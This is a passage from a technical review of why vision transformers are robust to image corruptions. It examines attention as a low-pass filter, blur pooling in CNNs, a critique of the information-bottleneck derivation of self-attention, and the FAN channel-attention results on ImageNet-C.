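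Correlated noise reduces the benefit as well. If every pair of tokens has a noise correlation of $\rho$, equal weights leave a variance of

$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right).$$

For 196 tokens and a correlation of only 0.1, averaging cuts the standard deviation about threefold instead of 14-fold. Some correlation is hard to avoid after the first layers. Park and Kim (2021) showed that an ordinary convolution makes neighbouring features correlated even when its input is independent noise, because neighbouring outputs share some inputs. A corruption like fog violates the independence assumption even more, because it changes many tokens in a similar way. Averaging should therefore help mainly against noise.

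The derivation also assumes fixed weights, but noise can change the weights in self-attention, so smoothing the features does not always remove the noise. Suppose four clean tokens all equal 1, and noise turns the third into a 3. Equal weights give 1.5 everywhere, an error of 0.5. Self-attention with all learned matrices set to 1 gives about (2.42, 2.42, 2.99, 2.42). These outputs are more alike than the inputs, so attention has acted as a low-pass filter, but the root-mean-square error has risen from 1.0 to 1.6 because the other three tokens have moved towards the noisy one.

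### The softmax theorem

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, proved that any attention matrix produced by a softmax is a low-pass filter in a particular sense. Let $\text{DC}[z]$ be the constant component of a signal $z$ and $\text{HC}[z]$ everything else. For $A = \text{softmax}(P)$, with any scores $P$,

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \frac{\lVert \text{HC}[A^t z] \rVert_2}{\lVert \text{DC}[A^t z] \rVert_2} = 0.$$

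Repeated application leaves only the constant component. The reason is that every entry of $A$ is positive and every row sums to one. A constant signal then passes through unchanged, while the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that all other eigenvalues have a magnitude below 1. For two tokens with the values 1 and 3, the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

keeps the mean at 2 and multiplies the difference by 0.8. After 12 applications, 7% of the difference remains.

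The theorem concerns the limit, and a single layer can behave differently. A softmax matrix can come arbitrarily close to swapping the two middle tokens of (1, 1, 3, 3), which would produce roughly (1, 3, 1, 3) and turn a gradual pattern into the fastest possible one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also gave a bound for one layer:

$$\lVert \text{HC}[\text{SA}(X)] \rVert_F \le \sqrt{\frac{n e^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha} + n - 1}}\; \lVert W_V \rVert_2\, \lVert \text{HC}[X] \rVert_F,$$

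where $n$ is the number of tokens, $\alpha$ is the largest absolute score and $W_V$ is the value matrix. The square root is never below 1. With 196 tokens and a largest score of 1, it is about 2.7, so the bound guarantees a reduction only if the value matrix shrinks its input by more than that factor.

Skip connections weaken the effect further. Adding the input back turns $A$ into $I + A$, which doubles the constant component and multiplies the difference in the two-token example by 1.8. Relative to the constant component, the difference now shrinks by only 10% per block, and 28% of it remains after 12 blocks. The skip connection also adds back the original noise. With equal weights on 196 tokens, the noise ends up slightly larger than in the input, while any signal shared by all tokens doubles, so the noise relative to that signal falls by a factor of about two instead of 14.

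Learned matrices can reverse the filter. If the value and output matrices together multiply by −1, the block subtracts the average from the token, which is a high-pass operation. This could be how early attention layers strengthen high frequencies. The nonlinear functions in channel MLPs can also create high frequencies from low ones. Wang, Zheng and colleagues concluded that these parts only slow the loss of high frequencies, but Park and Kim (2022) were right to caution that the theorem doesn't guarantee low-pass behaviour for a whole attention block.

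The theorem also applies beyond self-attention, because it does not depend on how the scores are computed. It covers RandFormer's frozen random matrix, which has passed through a softmax. With 196 tokens, applying this matrix once typically shrinks the non-constant part about 50-fold, which probably makes it a stronger smoother than most trained attention. Average pooling also smooths, and a three-token average cuts the amplitude of the highest-frequency wave to a third. PoolFormer subtracts the token before the skip connection adds it back, so its block avoids most of the dilution described above. If smoothing were enough for corruption robustness, RandFormer and PoolFormer should be robust relative to their clean accuracy. This prediction still needs testing on ImageNet-C.

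Researchers who work on clean accuracy usually treat the low-pass effect as a defect. Wang, Zheng and colleagues split the attention matrix into a uniform average and a remainder,

$$A = \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top + \left(A - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right),$$

and let the network amplify the remainder. This and a related method that rescales the features raised accuracy by up to 1.1 points for DeiT and 0.5 for Swin. *Learning Advanced Self-Attention for Linear Transformers in the Singular Value Domain* (2025) restates the theorem for attention as a filter on a graph of tokens. *Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer* (2025) uses the same split, and *Frequency-Dynamic Attention Modulation for Dense Prediction* (2025) adds a high-pass complement to each attention layer. Testing such networks on ImageNet-C would be informative, since amplifying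 high frequencies ought to make them less robust to noise if the low-pass account is right.

### Blur pooling

The more common test instead adds smoothing to a CNN. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) did this before vision transformers existed, to reduce aliasing. CNNs shrink their feature maps by keeping only some positions, a step called subsampling. Aliasing occurs when the features vary too quickly for the coarser grid, so their high frequencies reappear as false low-frequency patterns.

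Zhang illustrated the problem with the signal (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1). Max pooling over pairs gives (0, 1, 0, 1), but if the signal is shifted by one position, it gives (1, 1, 1, 1). He instead took the maximum at every position, blurred the result, and then subsampled. The two outputs become (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75), which are much closer. When a convolution moved in steps of two, he instead computed it at every position, applied the ReLU, and then blurred and subsampled.

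The blur has fixed weights, so it adds no learned parameters. Zhang tried three filters of increasing width on ResNet-50, leaving its first convolution unblurred to save computation. The two-dimensional weights are products of the values in the first column.

| Filter | Independent noise left | Clean accuracy | Raw corruption error | Normalized mCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 76.2 | 60.6 | 76.4 |
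| (1, 1) | 50% | 76.8 | 59.5 | 75.2 |
| (1, 2, 1) | 38% | 76.8 | 58.4 | 73.7 |
| (1, 4, 6, 4, 1) | 27% | 77.0 | 58.1 | 73.4 |

The second column follows from the formula for independent noise. Corruption error falls in the same order. The widest filter could remove almost three quarters of independent noise at each subsampling step, yet it lowered the raw error by only 2.4 points. Two likely reasons are that neighbouring features are correlated and that ResNet-50 already averages its last 49 positions before classifying.

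The pattern across corruptions fits the prediction fairly well. The widest filter lowered raw error by 4.2 to 4.7 points on the three types of noise, 4.4 on pixelation and 3.5 on JPEG compression. It made almost no difference to motion blur or elastic distortion. It also lowered error by 2.7 points on zoom blur and 2.8 on fog, which the noise-averaging argument does not explain.

### A fairer baseline and stronger augmentation

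*Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (Vasconcelos et al., 2021) argues that a network needs fixed blur only where it can't learn its own. ResNet-50's first convolution has a 7 × 7 kernel, which is wide enough to act as a low-pass filter. But some of its skip connections use a 1 × 1 convolution that reads only one position in four, and no choice of weights can make a 1 × 1 kernel smooth across positions.

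Their experiments on clean images supported this. A small blur on those skip connections raised accuracy from 76.5% to 77.2%, and adding blur at the max pooling layer and inside the blocks that subsample brought it to 77.5%. Blurring the first convolution lowered accuracy slightly, to 76.1%. Blurring all layers lowered it to 73.9% with the smallest filter and 68.0% with a wide one. An earlier version of the work, *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks* (2020), reports that filters away from subsampling steps also reduced robustness to image corruptions.

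Vasconcelos and colleagues compared the full design's normalized mCE of 70.0 with the published 76.7 for ResNet-50, but most of that 6.7-point improvement probably isn't due to the filters. Their own ResNet-50 without filters, trained with the same code for 180 epochs, scored 71.2. The filtered network trained for only 90 epochs and had almost the same clean accuracy (77.5% against 77.4%). This suggests a gain of about 1.2 points at equal clean accuracy, although the difference in training length makes the estimate imprecise.

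The comparison is better matched with RandAugment, which is also part of the DeiT recipe. The filtered and unfiltered networks all trained for 180 epochs. The unfiltered network scored 67.4 and four filtered versions scored between 65.2 and 66.2, an improvement of 1.2 to 2.2 points. RandAugment alone improved the score by 3.8 points.

The next table gives the average gain, in normalized points, on each group of corruptions. Zhang's figures are for his widest filter, with his raw results converted using AlexNet's errors. The last column is for the best filtered network with RandAugment. The figures for Vasconcelos and colleagues come from rounded scores, so differences of a few tenths mean little.

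| Corruptions | Zhang | Vasconcelos and colleagues, no augmentation | Vasconcelos and colleagues, RandAugment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | 4.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Blur | 1.7 | −0.3 | 3.3 |
| Weather | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Digital | 3.9 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| All 15 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

With RandAugment, the filters help most on blur and least on noise, the reverse of what the low-pass explanation predicts. RandAugment had already cut the errors on noise by 10 to 14 points, so the filters may have had less noise sensitivity left to correct. Vasconcelos and colleagues excluded operations such as contrast and brightness from their augmentation because these overlap with ImageNet-C. Without augmentation, the gains are also uneven, and a seven-point gain on frost makes up almost half the total.

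Vasconcelos and colleagues removed one of 16 frequency bands from the test images at a time. The filtered network was more accurate than the baseline whichever band was missing. The network trained with RandAugment beat the baseline only when the missing band was among the lowest, and did worse than the baseline when any other band was missing. Training can therefore change which frequencies a network relies on, so differences between a ViT and a ResNet in such tests may come partly from how they were trained.

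They also tested whether a smoother activation would help, since the sharp bend in ReLU creates more high frequencies than a smooth function like GELU or Swish. Replacing ReLU with Swish did not improve robustness by itself, with a normalized mCE of 71.6 against the baseline's 71.2. With RandAugment, it gave a gain of 0.5 points. GELU therefore probably explains little of DeiT-S's advantage under corruption, even though it had a large effect in Bai and colleagues' adversarial tests.

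### Blur as a small ensemble

Park and Kim (2021) gave a different reason for why blur helps. Averaging nearby features is like averaging the predictions of several similar networks, an ensemble, which makes the features less variable and the network easier to train. In their design, a smoothing layer limits the size of the features with the function

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\tau \tanh(z/\tau)\big), \qquad \tau = 10,$$

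and then averages each 2 × 2 square. One such layer goes before each subsampling step.

On ImageNet, this smoothing raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.0% to 76.9%, about the same gain as Zhang's. On CIFAR-100-C, which applies the 15 corruptions to 32-pixel images in 100 classes, a smoothed ResNet-18 had lower corruption error and gave more reliable probabilities. In the frequency-band test, smoothing also made ResNet-50 more robust to noise above 0.3$\pi$. They did not report an ImageNet-C score, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with the other experiments.

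Several of Park and Kim's results suggest that smoothing changes training as well as filtering noise at test time. A smoothed ResNet-18 reached a lower loss on its training images, and the loss changed less sharply when they altered the weights. Blur alone harmed networks whose stages don't end in normalization and ReLU, but it helped again when they added the limiting function before it. They concluded that the benefits of blur pooling do not come from preventing aliasing. Vasconcelos and colleagues' results on filter placement suggest otherwise, since a filter helped most where a layer couldn't prevent aliasing itself. Preventing aliasing and the effects Park and Kim describe could both contribute.

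The two explanations have different implications for the comparison with transformers. Because attention also averages features, an ensemble effect could carry over to it, as Park and Kim (2022) argued. If the cause is aliasing, DeiT-S could be more robust because of its backbone, whatever mixer it uses, since its constant grid avoids ResNet-50's repeated subsampling.

CNNs also already have a strong smoother in their final average. When Park and Kim (2021) replaced this average in a ResNet-18 with an MLP classifier, the network became less robust to corruption. They also found that adding a single smoothing layer helped most after the third of four stages and least after the last, just before the final average. If transformers benefit from averaging, their advantage must come from averaging earlier or more often.

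### Smoothing inside transformers

Qian, Shao and colleagues (2021) found in *Blending Anti-Aliasing into Vision Transformer* that adding a blur to a transformer can help, which suggests that attention doesn't already supply all the smoothing a network can use. They smoothed the output of the attention layer before the skip connection added the input back. Their best version mixed eight fixed filters according to the features, then applied batch normalization.

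| Position of the filter | DeiT-S clean accuracy | Swin-T clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79.8 | 81.2 |
| After the patch layer | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| After attention | 80.7 | 82.0 |
| After attention and the skip connection | 78.1 | 79.8 |

The position matters here too, because smoothing only the attention output lets the skip connection carry fine detail, whereas smoothing after the addition removes that detail from both paths. Smoothing alone accounts for less of the gain than the table suggests. On Swin-T, a fixed Gaussian blur reached 81.5%, an improvement of 0.3 points, and the adaptive filters added the remaining 0.5. Qian and colleagues also report better robustness. Further smoothing evidently still helps, even if attention acts as a low-pass filter.

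Some of a transformer's noise filtering probably happens before the first attention layer. A 16 × 16 patch layer can average 256 pixels in each colour channel, reducing independent pixel noise by a factor of 16. ResNet-50's 7 × 7 first layer can average only 49, reducing it by a factor of 7. Neither layer necessarily learns to average this way, but the difference is consistent with Wang, Bai and colleagues' finding that 16-pixel patches made their CNNs more robust.

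More recent evidence also points to the patch layer. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) examines CLIP models fine-tuned against adversarial attacks. After fine-tuning, the convolution that forms the patches had shifted towards low frequencies, and the pattern in the first attention block barely depended on the image. These changes made the transformer more robust to adversarial attacks, but the paper's fine-tuning results do not test robustness to noise or fog.

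Two other papers complicate the contrast between low-pass attention and high-pass convolution. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) finds that much of the damage from adversarial perturbations aimed at ViTs comes from low and middle frequencies, which is consistent with ViTs' weakness to low-frequency noise. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) studies attention between text and images in vision-language models, where the wording of a prompt changes which frequencies the attention passes. Most of the filter's weight lies in the middle bands, so this kind of attention isn't a plain low-pass filter.

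### How much of the gap smoothing closes

With RandAugment, blur improves results by 1.2 to 2.2 normalized points, or roughly 1 to 1.7 points of raw error. DeiT-S led ResNet-50 by 7.5 raw points when Bai and colleagues trained both with the full DeiT recipe, and by 4.3 when they gave ResNet-50 its best 100-epoch recipe. Blur would close an eighth to a quarter of the larger gap, or a fifth to two fifths of the smaller one. This assumes that blur would help as much under those recipes, which no experiment here has tested.

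Part of the gain also reflects generally better recognition. The best filtered network with RandAugment had 1.3 points lower error on clean images. In Bai and colleagues' 300-epoch runs, moving from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 raised clean accuracy by 2.1 points and lowered raw corruption error by 4.5. At that rate, 1.3 points of clean accuracy could account for the filters' entire effect. This comparison is rough, because adding depth and adding blur are different changes, but it makes a large benefit specific to corruption unlikely.

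Smoothing looks more important when compared with the controlled swap between ConvFormer and CAFormer. At equal clean accuracy, attention lowered normalized mCE by one to two points in that swap, and blur lowered ResNet-50's by about 1.2 in the closest comparison available. Smoothing could therefore plausibly explain what attention adds, but it is much less clear that it does. ConvFormer has none of ResNet-50's 1 × 1 subsampling convolutions, and its wider kernels could learn to prevent aliasing. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that fixed filters raised clean accuracy by 1.0 point in ResNet-50 but only 0.2 to 0.3 in EfficientNet-B0, a CNN with fewer of these bottlenecks. Blur would probably help ConvFormer less as well. Adding it to both ConvFormer and CAFormer would show whether attention's lead shrinks, and whether it shrinks most on noise.

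MLP-Mixer's results offer some indirect support for the low-pass account. Its spatial MLP has no softmax and can use negative weights, so it doesn't have to smooth, and its corruption error is higher than a comparable ViT's. But ResMLP-12's largest deficit against DeiT-S was on fog, which changes neighbouring tokens together, so averaging them should help little. Even if smoothing explains much of a transformer's resistance to noise, the transformer's advantage on fog needs another explanation.

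## Visual grouping and the information bottleneck in fully attentional networks

Zhou and colleagues proposed that self-attention groups the tokens that belong to the same object, while noise that doesn't fit any group fades as the features pass through the network. On this view, attention is more selective than in the low-pass filtering account, where it acts as a kind of blur and mixes tokens whether or not they belong together. Grouping could in principle help with fog as well as noise, since the patches of a foggy dog still resemble one another.

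The idea came from observing that ViTs often learn to separate objects from their background without being trained to. Zhou and colleagues supported it with measurements inside networks and by deriving self-attention from the information bottleneck principle. They then built the fully attentional network (FAN), which also applies attention to channels. FAN makes fewer errors under corruption, but the improvement comes mostly from its treatment of channels, so it provides little evidence about attention between tokens.

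### Counting groups of tokens

Zhou and colleagues estimated how many groups the tokens form by computing the similarity of every pair of output tokens, $S_{ij} = z_i^\top z_j$, and counting the eigenvalues of this matrix above a threshold. For example, four orthogonal unit-length tokens have the eigenvalues (1, 1, 1, 1). If the tokens instead form two identical pairs that are orthogonal to each other, the eigenvalues are (2, 2, 0, 0), which counts as two groups.

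They fed Gaussian noise into ViT-S and FAN-S and tracked this count at each block, along with the magnitude of the features, which they used to measure the remaining noise. The two fell together over the middle blocks, more clearly in FAN-S. In ResNet-50, the noise fell mainly where the network downsamples its feature grid, levelled off across the ordinary convolution blocks, and fell less overall than in the transformers.

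These results show a correlation between grouping and noise reduction, but not that one causes the other. Any two quantities that fall with depth will be correlated. Averaging is also an obvious common cause, since it makes tokens more alike and reduces noise. Four identical tokens have the eigenvalues (4, 0, 0, 0), so a mixer that blurs the whole image into one average would appear to have formed a single group. RandFormer's frozen random matrix would come close to this without any information about objects.

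The choice of input is another problem. Pure noise contains no objects to group, and even if a network responds weakly to it, adding noise to a photograph may still change the features substantially. Zhou and colleagues also show the token clusters for a snowy photograph, where they follow the objects fairly well, but the pictures don't measure how much the grouping helps. A more direct test would strengthen or weaken the grouping within one network and measure the network's error on ImageNet-C.

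### The information bottleneck

The theoretical argument starts from Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, who asked how to compress a signal $X$ into a shorter code $Z$ while keeping what it reveals about another variable $Y$. For example, $X$ could be a recording of speech and $Y$ the words spoken. They chose the code by solving

$$\min_{p(z \mid x)} \; I(X; Z) - \beta\, I(Z; Y).$$

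The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much knowing one variable tells us about the other. The first term rewards compression, the second rewards keeping relevant information, and $\beta$ sets the balance. At $\beta = 0$ the best code assigns every input to one point, and as $\beta$ grows the code becomes more detailed. (The introduction to Zhou and colleagues' paper describes the two terms the wrong way round, but their formula is correct.)

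Tishby and colleagues proved that the best code satisfies

$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{p(z)\, \exp\!\big(-\beta\, \text{KL}[p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid z)]\big)}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\, \exp\!\big(-\beta\, \text{KL}[p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid z')]\big)},$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. This is a soft form of clustering. Each input $x$ divides a total weight of one among the codes $z$, and it gives more weight to codes that make similar predictions about $Y$ and to codes that are already common. In practice, one alternates between updating the assignments and updating the clusters.

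### From clustering to a dot product

Zhou and colleagues applied this to the $N$ tokens of one image. The items to cluster are the token indices $i$, the clusters are $c$, and the relevant variable is the token's position in feature space. They described each token by a narrow Gaussian of width $\epsilon$ around its observed features $x_i$, and each cluster by a Gaussian with center $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$. For small $\epsilon$,

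$$\text{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[(\mu_c - x_i)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1} (\mu_c - x_i) + \log\det\Sigma_c\Big] + \text{const}.$$

Their next formula implicitly sets $\beta = 2$, which cancels the factor of one half. They then assumed that all clusters share one covariance $\Sigma$ and that every center has the same length, $\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c = 1$. The squared distance expands to

$$\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c \;-\; 2\,\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} x_i \;+\; x_i^\top \Sigma^{-1} x_i.$$

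The first term is now 1 for every cluster, and the last depends only on the token, so both cancel when the assignments are normalized. If the clusters are also equally large, the assignment becomes

$$q(c \mid i) = \frac{\exp(2\,\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} x_i)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(2\,\mu_{c'}^\top \Sigma^{-1} x_i)}.$$

This is a softmax over dot products, as in self-attention, with $\Sigma^{-1}x_i$ as the query and $\mu_c$ as the key. Each cluster's new center is an average of the tokens weighted by these assignments, and Zhou and colleagues treated the new centers as the attention layer's output tokens.

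The Gaussian clusters are a reasonable simplification, though one object can contain very different patches, such as a dog's eye and its fur. The derivation also assumes a small $\epsilon$, which is harder to accept in an explanation of robustness because Zhou and colleagues introduced $\epsilon$ as the noise between the clean and observed features. In addition, the derivation preserves information about where the *observed* tokens lie, without identifying which part of a token is signal.

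The shared covariance removes information about how much each cluster varies, which real clustering would use. Patches of blue sky are nearly identical, while patches of foliage vary a lot, so a token some distance from both centers is more likely to be foliage. With a separate covariance for each cluster, the last term of the expansion no longer cancels, and a dot product between query and key doesn't account for it.

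The assumption of equal-length centers matters even more. For a token at 1 on a line and two centers at 1 and 3, with a covariance of 1, clustering by distance gives the nearby center 98% of the weight. The dot-product formula gives 98% to the far center instead, because its larger value produces a larger score. This is why most of the attention went to the noise spike in the earlier example with the tokens (1, 1, 3, 1). Weights based on squared distance would have given the spike less than 1%. Layer normalization reduces the problem by keeping real tokens at similar lengths, but the learned query and key matrices can change those lengths.

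The derivation also omits the skip connections, channel MLPs and new learned matrices that come between one attention step and the next in a real transformer. Repeated clustering keeps the data fixed while the centers move, whereas each transformer layer replaces the tokens that supply both the data and the centers. Even if each step of the derivation were correct, a stack of attention layers would therefore only loosely resemble repeated updates of one clustering problem.

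### The factor log q(c)

In the standard solution, each cluster's weight includes its share of the data, $q(c)$, as a factor. Zhou and colleagues wrote $\log q(c)$ instead. A share is at most 1, so its logarithm is never positive, and their formula gives negative assignment probabilities. Normalizing again would make them positive but favor the wrong clusters. For a token equally far from two clusters that hold 90% and 10% of the data, the standard weights are 0.9 and 0.1. With logarithms, the normalized weights are about 0.04 and 0.96.

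The logarithm probably comes from a related method. Strouse and Schwab (2017), in *The information bottleneck and geometric clustering*, used a deterministic version of the bottleneck, which assigns each point to the single cluster with the largest value of

$$\log q(c) - \beta\,\text{KL}.$$

The logarithm is correct there because the formula compares scores. Those scores are exponentiated to get soft assignments, which turns $\log q(c)$ back into $q(c)$. Zhou and colleagues use notation that closely follows this setup.

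This error is easy to fix. If all clusters are the same size, the factor cancels. Otherwise, $\log q(c)$ can be added to each score inside the softmax. The published version instead moves the factor into the value matrix, which doesn't work because the value matrix transforms the input tokens the same way for every output, while the factor differs between output clusters.

A similar problem affects the size of the new centers. Averaging the tokens in a cluster requires dividing their sum by the number of tokens in that cluster, $n_c$, but Zhou and colleagues divided by the total number of tokens, $N$. With two equally large clusters, this makes each center half as long as it should be. With as many clusters as tokens, as in their formula, the centers become roughly $N$ times too short.

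Zhou and colleagues also cite a 2003 paper by Still and colleagues for the claim that the information bottleneck promotes clustered codes. Strouse and Schwab found errors that invalidate that paper's main results, including the claimed equivalence between the bottleneck and k-means, a standard clustering method. Zhou and colleagues avoid one of these errors by giving each token a Gaussian instead of a single point. However, the ordinary bottleneck tends to use every available cluster, so when there are as many clusters as tokens, nothing in the setup forces the tokens into a few groups.

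### Which way the softmax runs

The most serious gap is in the normalization. Let $s_{ci}$ be the score between output $c$ and input token $i$. Both methods compute a sum over input tokens, but with different weights:

$$\text{clustering: } \frac{e^{s_{ci}}}{\sum_{c'} e^{s_{c'i}}}, \qquad \text{self-attention: } \frac{e^{s_{ci}}}{\sum_{i'} e^{s_{ci'}}}.$$

In clustering, each input token's weights across the outputs sum to one, so the outputs compete for the token. In self-attention, each output's weights across the input tokens sum to one, independently of the other outputs, so every output can concentrate its weight on the same token.

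The difference matters when tokens are noisy. Suppose three tokens should all equal 1, but noise has changed the first to 3, and the first token has a high score for two outputs.

| Input token | Value | $e^{s}$ for both outputs | Clustering weight | Self-attention weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 3 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Output | | | 1.67 | 2.6 |

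Clustering splits each token evenly between the two outputs, so each output is the plain average, 1.67. Self-attention gives 2.6 for both. A proof that clustering removes noise would therefore not apply to self-attention.

The final matrix formula in Zhou and colleagues' proof obscures this difference. Their score matrix has a row for each token and a column for each cluster, and they normalize along the rows. Summing over tokens then requires transposing the matrix before multiplying it by the values, but they leave out the transpose. The resulting formula looks exactly like self-attention but is no longer the clustering update they started from.

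A different calculation does lead to self-attention's normalization. Suppose that each token is a noisy copy of one of several known prototypes, all equally likely. The best estimate of the clean token, in the sense of least squared error, is the average of the prototypes weighted by the probability that each one produced it:

$$\hat{x}_i = \sum_c q(c \mid i)\, \mu_c.$$

Here both the normalization and the sum run over the prototypes, as they run over the attended tokens in self-attention. This makes attention a plausible noise filter, but only if the prototypes are clean. In self-attention, the other tokens of the same image serve as prototypes, and the corruption has usually damaged them too.

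### Attention that does cluster

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) had already used the clustering normalization in a form of attention that assigns the features of an image to a small number of vectors called slots. Each feature divides its weight among the slots, each slot takes a weighted mean of the features, and a learned update refines the slots over three rounds. *When Slots Compete* (2026) describes the method as a learned form of soft k-means.

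On three sets of simple synthetic scenes, Slot Attention separated objects well without labels for them. Its agreement with the true grouping was 98.8%, 91.3% and 99.5%, where 100% is perfect. When Locatello and colleagues used the usual self-attention normalization instead, it removed the competition between slots and made the results significantly worse, which suggests that the direction of the softmax affects grouping. Slot Attention also has far fewer slots than features, so it has to compress, while self-attention produces as many tokens as it receives.

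Even the clustering normalization doesn't guarantee stable groups. *Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026) points out that the weighted mean rescales each slot's weights so they add up to one. When an object disappears behind another in a video, its slot receives only weak scores, but the rescaling amplifies them, and the slot starts to absorb tokens from other objects or the background.

### Limiting what attention can transmit

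Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, added information bottlenecks to a small ViT instead of assuming that attention already acts as one. The network had 12 blocks with three heads each, and every head's output passed through a noisy channel before it reached the rest of the network. Training penalized the information sent through these 36 channels, with a penalty that ranged from zero to a level at which attention could transmit almost nothing.

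On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, the network reached 78.2% accuracy with ordinary attention and 69.2% with the attention blocks removed. Sending about one nat (1.44 bits) of information for every ten patches recovered one or two percentage points, and about one nat per patch recovered roughly two more. The network could therefore get most of the information it needed to recognize these images from separate patches.

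The first information that attention transmitted under a strong penalty has something to do with grouping. At the highest penalty that Murphy examined in detail, only one head remained active, and it mostly signalled whether similar patches appeared elsewhere in the image. Murphy confirmed this by copying a random patch to 4, 16 or 64 other places; more copies shifted the head's message further. Networks trained from three random seeds all developed such a head. But repeated patches often come from a texture, such as grass, so signalling repetition falls well short of grouping patches into objects.

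Murphy measured only clean accuracy. Running the same networks on corrupted images would be a good test of the bottleneck account. If discarding information makes attention robust, a network with a moderate penalty should lose less accuracy under corruption than an unrestricted one with similar clean accuracy. The bottlenecks had to be added because ordinary ViT training has no explicit penalty on the information that attention transmits.

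### The FAN block

Zhou and colleagues built FAN on the idea that each attention head forms its own bottleneck and that the next step should combine the heads selectively. They kept self-attention between tokens and made the channel MLP, the second half of the block, depend on the image as well.

In the first version, which is similar to the attention in a network called XCiT, the channels attend to one another. With $Z$ now arranged as one row per channel and one column per token,

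$$\text{CA}(Z) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(W_Q' Z)(W_K' Z)^\top}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\text{MLP}(Z),$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens. Channels that are active in similar places receive large weights and combine. The attention matrix compares every channel with every other, so at 384 channels it has 147,456 entries, nearly four times as many as a token attention matrix for 196 tokens.

The second version, efficient channel attention (ECA), replaces this matrix with one number per channel. It first averages all channels at each position to get $\bar{Z}$, a rough map of where the features are strong. It then applies a softmax over positions to this map and to each channel, and compares them:

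$$g = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{W_Q'\,\text{softmax}(Z)\;\text{softmax}(\bar{Z})^\top}{\sqrt{n}}\right), \qquad \text{ECA}(Z) = g \odot \text{MLP}(Z).$$

The number $g$ scales a whole channel. ECA resembles the squeeze-and-excitation step in the modified ResNet-50, but it uses the positional information that squeeze-and-excitation loses by averaging. The selection of channels must depend mostly on the learned matrix $W_Q'$, because if it were the identity, the comparison value for 196 tokens would lie between 0 and 1/14, and every channel would get a scaling factor between 0.50 and 0.52.

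The channel half of a FAN block also passes a little information between tokens, because the scaling depends on all positions. For comparisons with other published networks, Zhou and colleagues also gave the MLP a depthwise convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens directly.

### How much the channel step helps

The FAN block lowered the normalized mCE of all three networks that Zhou and colleagues tested.

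| Network | Without FAN | With FAN | Gain | Corrupted accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-S | 56.2 | 51.4 | 4.8 | 58.1 to 61.7 |
| Swin-T | 59.6 | 54.5 | 5.1 | 55.4 to 59.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 54.8 | 53.1 | 1.7 | 59.1 to 60.8 |

ViT-S and Swin-T already had self-attention between tokens before the change, so their gains come from the channel half of the block or from other differences introduced at the same time. These gains are not evidence that token attention causes robustness. They could even be evidence against this, because a change outside token attention lowered mCE by more than the 2.4 to 4.3 points gained by replacing convolution with attention in the ConvFormer and CAFormer pairs at 224 pixels.

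The ConvNeXt-T result is harder to interpret because Zhou and colleagues' FAN version of ConvNeXt also introduces self-attention in the later stages, so both halves of the block change at once. Even so, the gain is the smallest of the three, and it nearly disappears if we use the mCE of 53.2 that they list for ConvNeXt-T in another table.

Swin-T with FAN blocks still restricts attention to windows, but its mCE of 54.5 is lower than the 56.2 of ViT-S with global attention. This also weakens Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that Swin is less robust than DeiT because its windows prevent attention from grouping tokens across the whole image. The windows may still hurt Swin, but the channel step alone can make up for it.

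Zhou and colleagues next compared three versions of the channel step in the same ViT-based network. The last column gives the corrupted accuracy expected from clean accuracy alone, based on a straight line through their results for DeiT-S (79.9% clean, 58.1% corrupted) and the larger DeiT-B (81.8% and 62.7%).

| Channel step | Clean accuracy | Normalized mCE | Corrupted accuracy | Expected from clean accuracy |
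| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Channel self-attention | 81.3 | 51.4 | 61.7 | 61.5 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 81.2 | 50.0 | 62.0 | 61.2 |
| ECA | 82.5 | 47.7 | 64.6 | 64.4 |

All three versions are within a point of the line, though the line is based on only two networks, so small departures from it mean little. FAN seems to lower corruption error by making the network better at recognizing objects in general, by about as much as a much larger DeiT would. This is useful, since FAN-S has 28 million parameters and DeiT-B has close to 90 million, but it isn't evidence that grouping gives special protection against corruption.

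Squeeze-and-excitation matched channel self-attention with about half the memory, although it does not group channels. Simple image-dependent scaling therefore provides most of the benefit attributed to the more elaborate mechanism.

ECA's further gain of 2.3 points over squeeze-and-excitation may not come entirely from its use of positions. Zhou and colleagues added the depthwise convolution for their comparison with other published networks, and the ECA network has the same clean accuracy and mCE there. If the other two versions lacked that convolution, it could account for part of the difference. FAN-S also has over a quarter more parameters than ViT-S, so the comparison with the original network is not fully controlled either.

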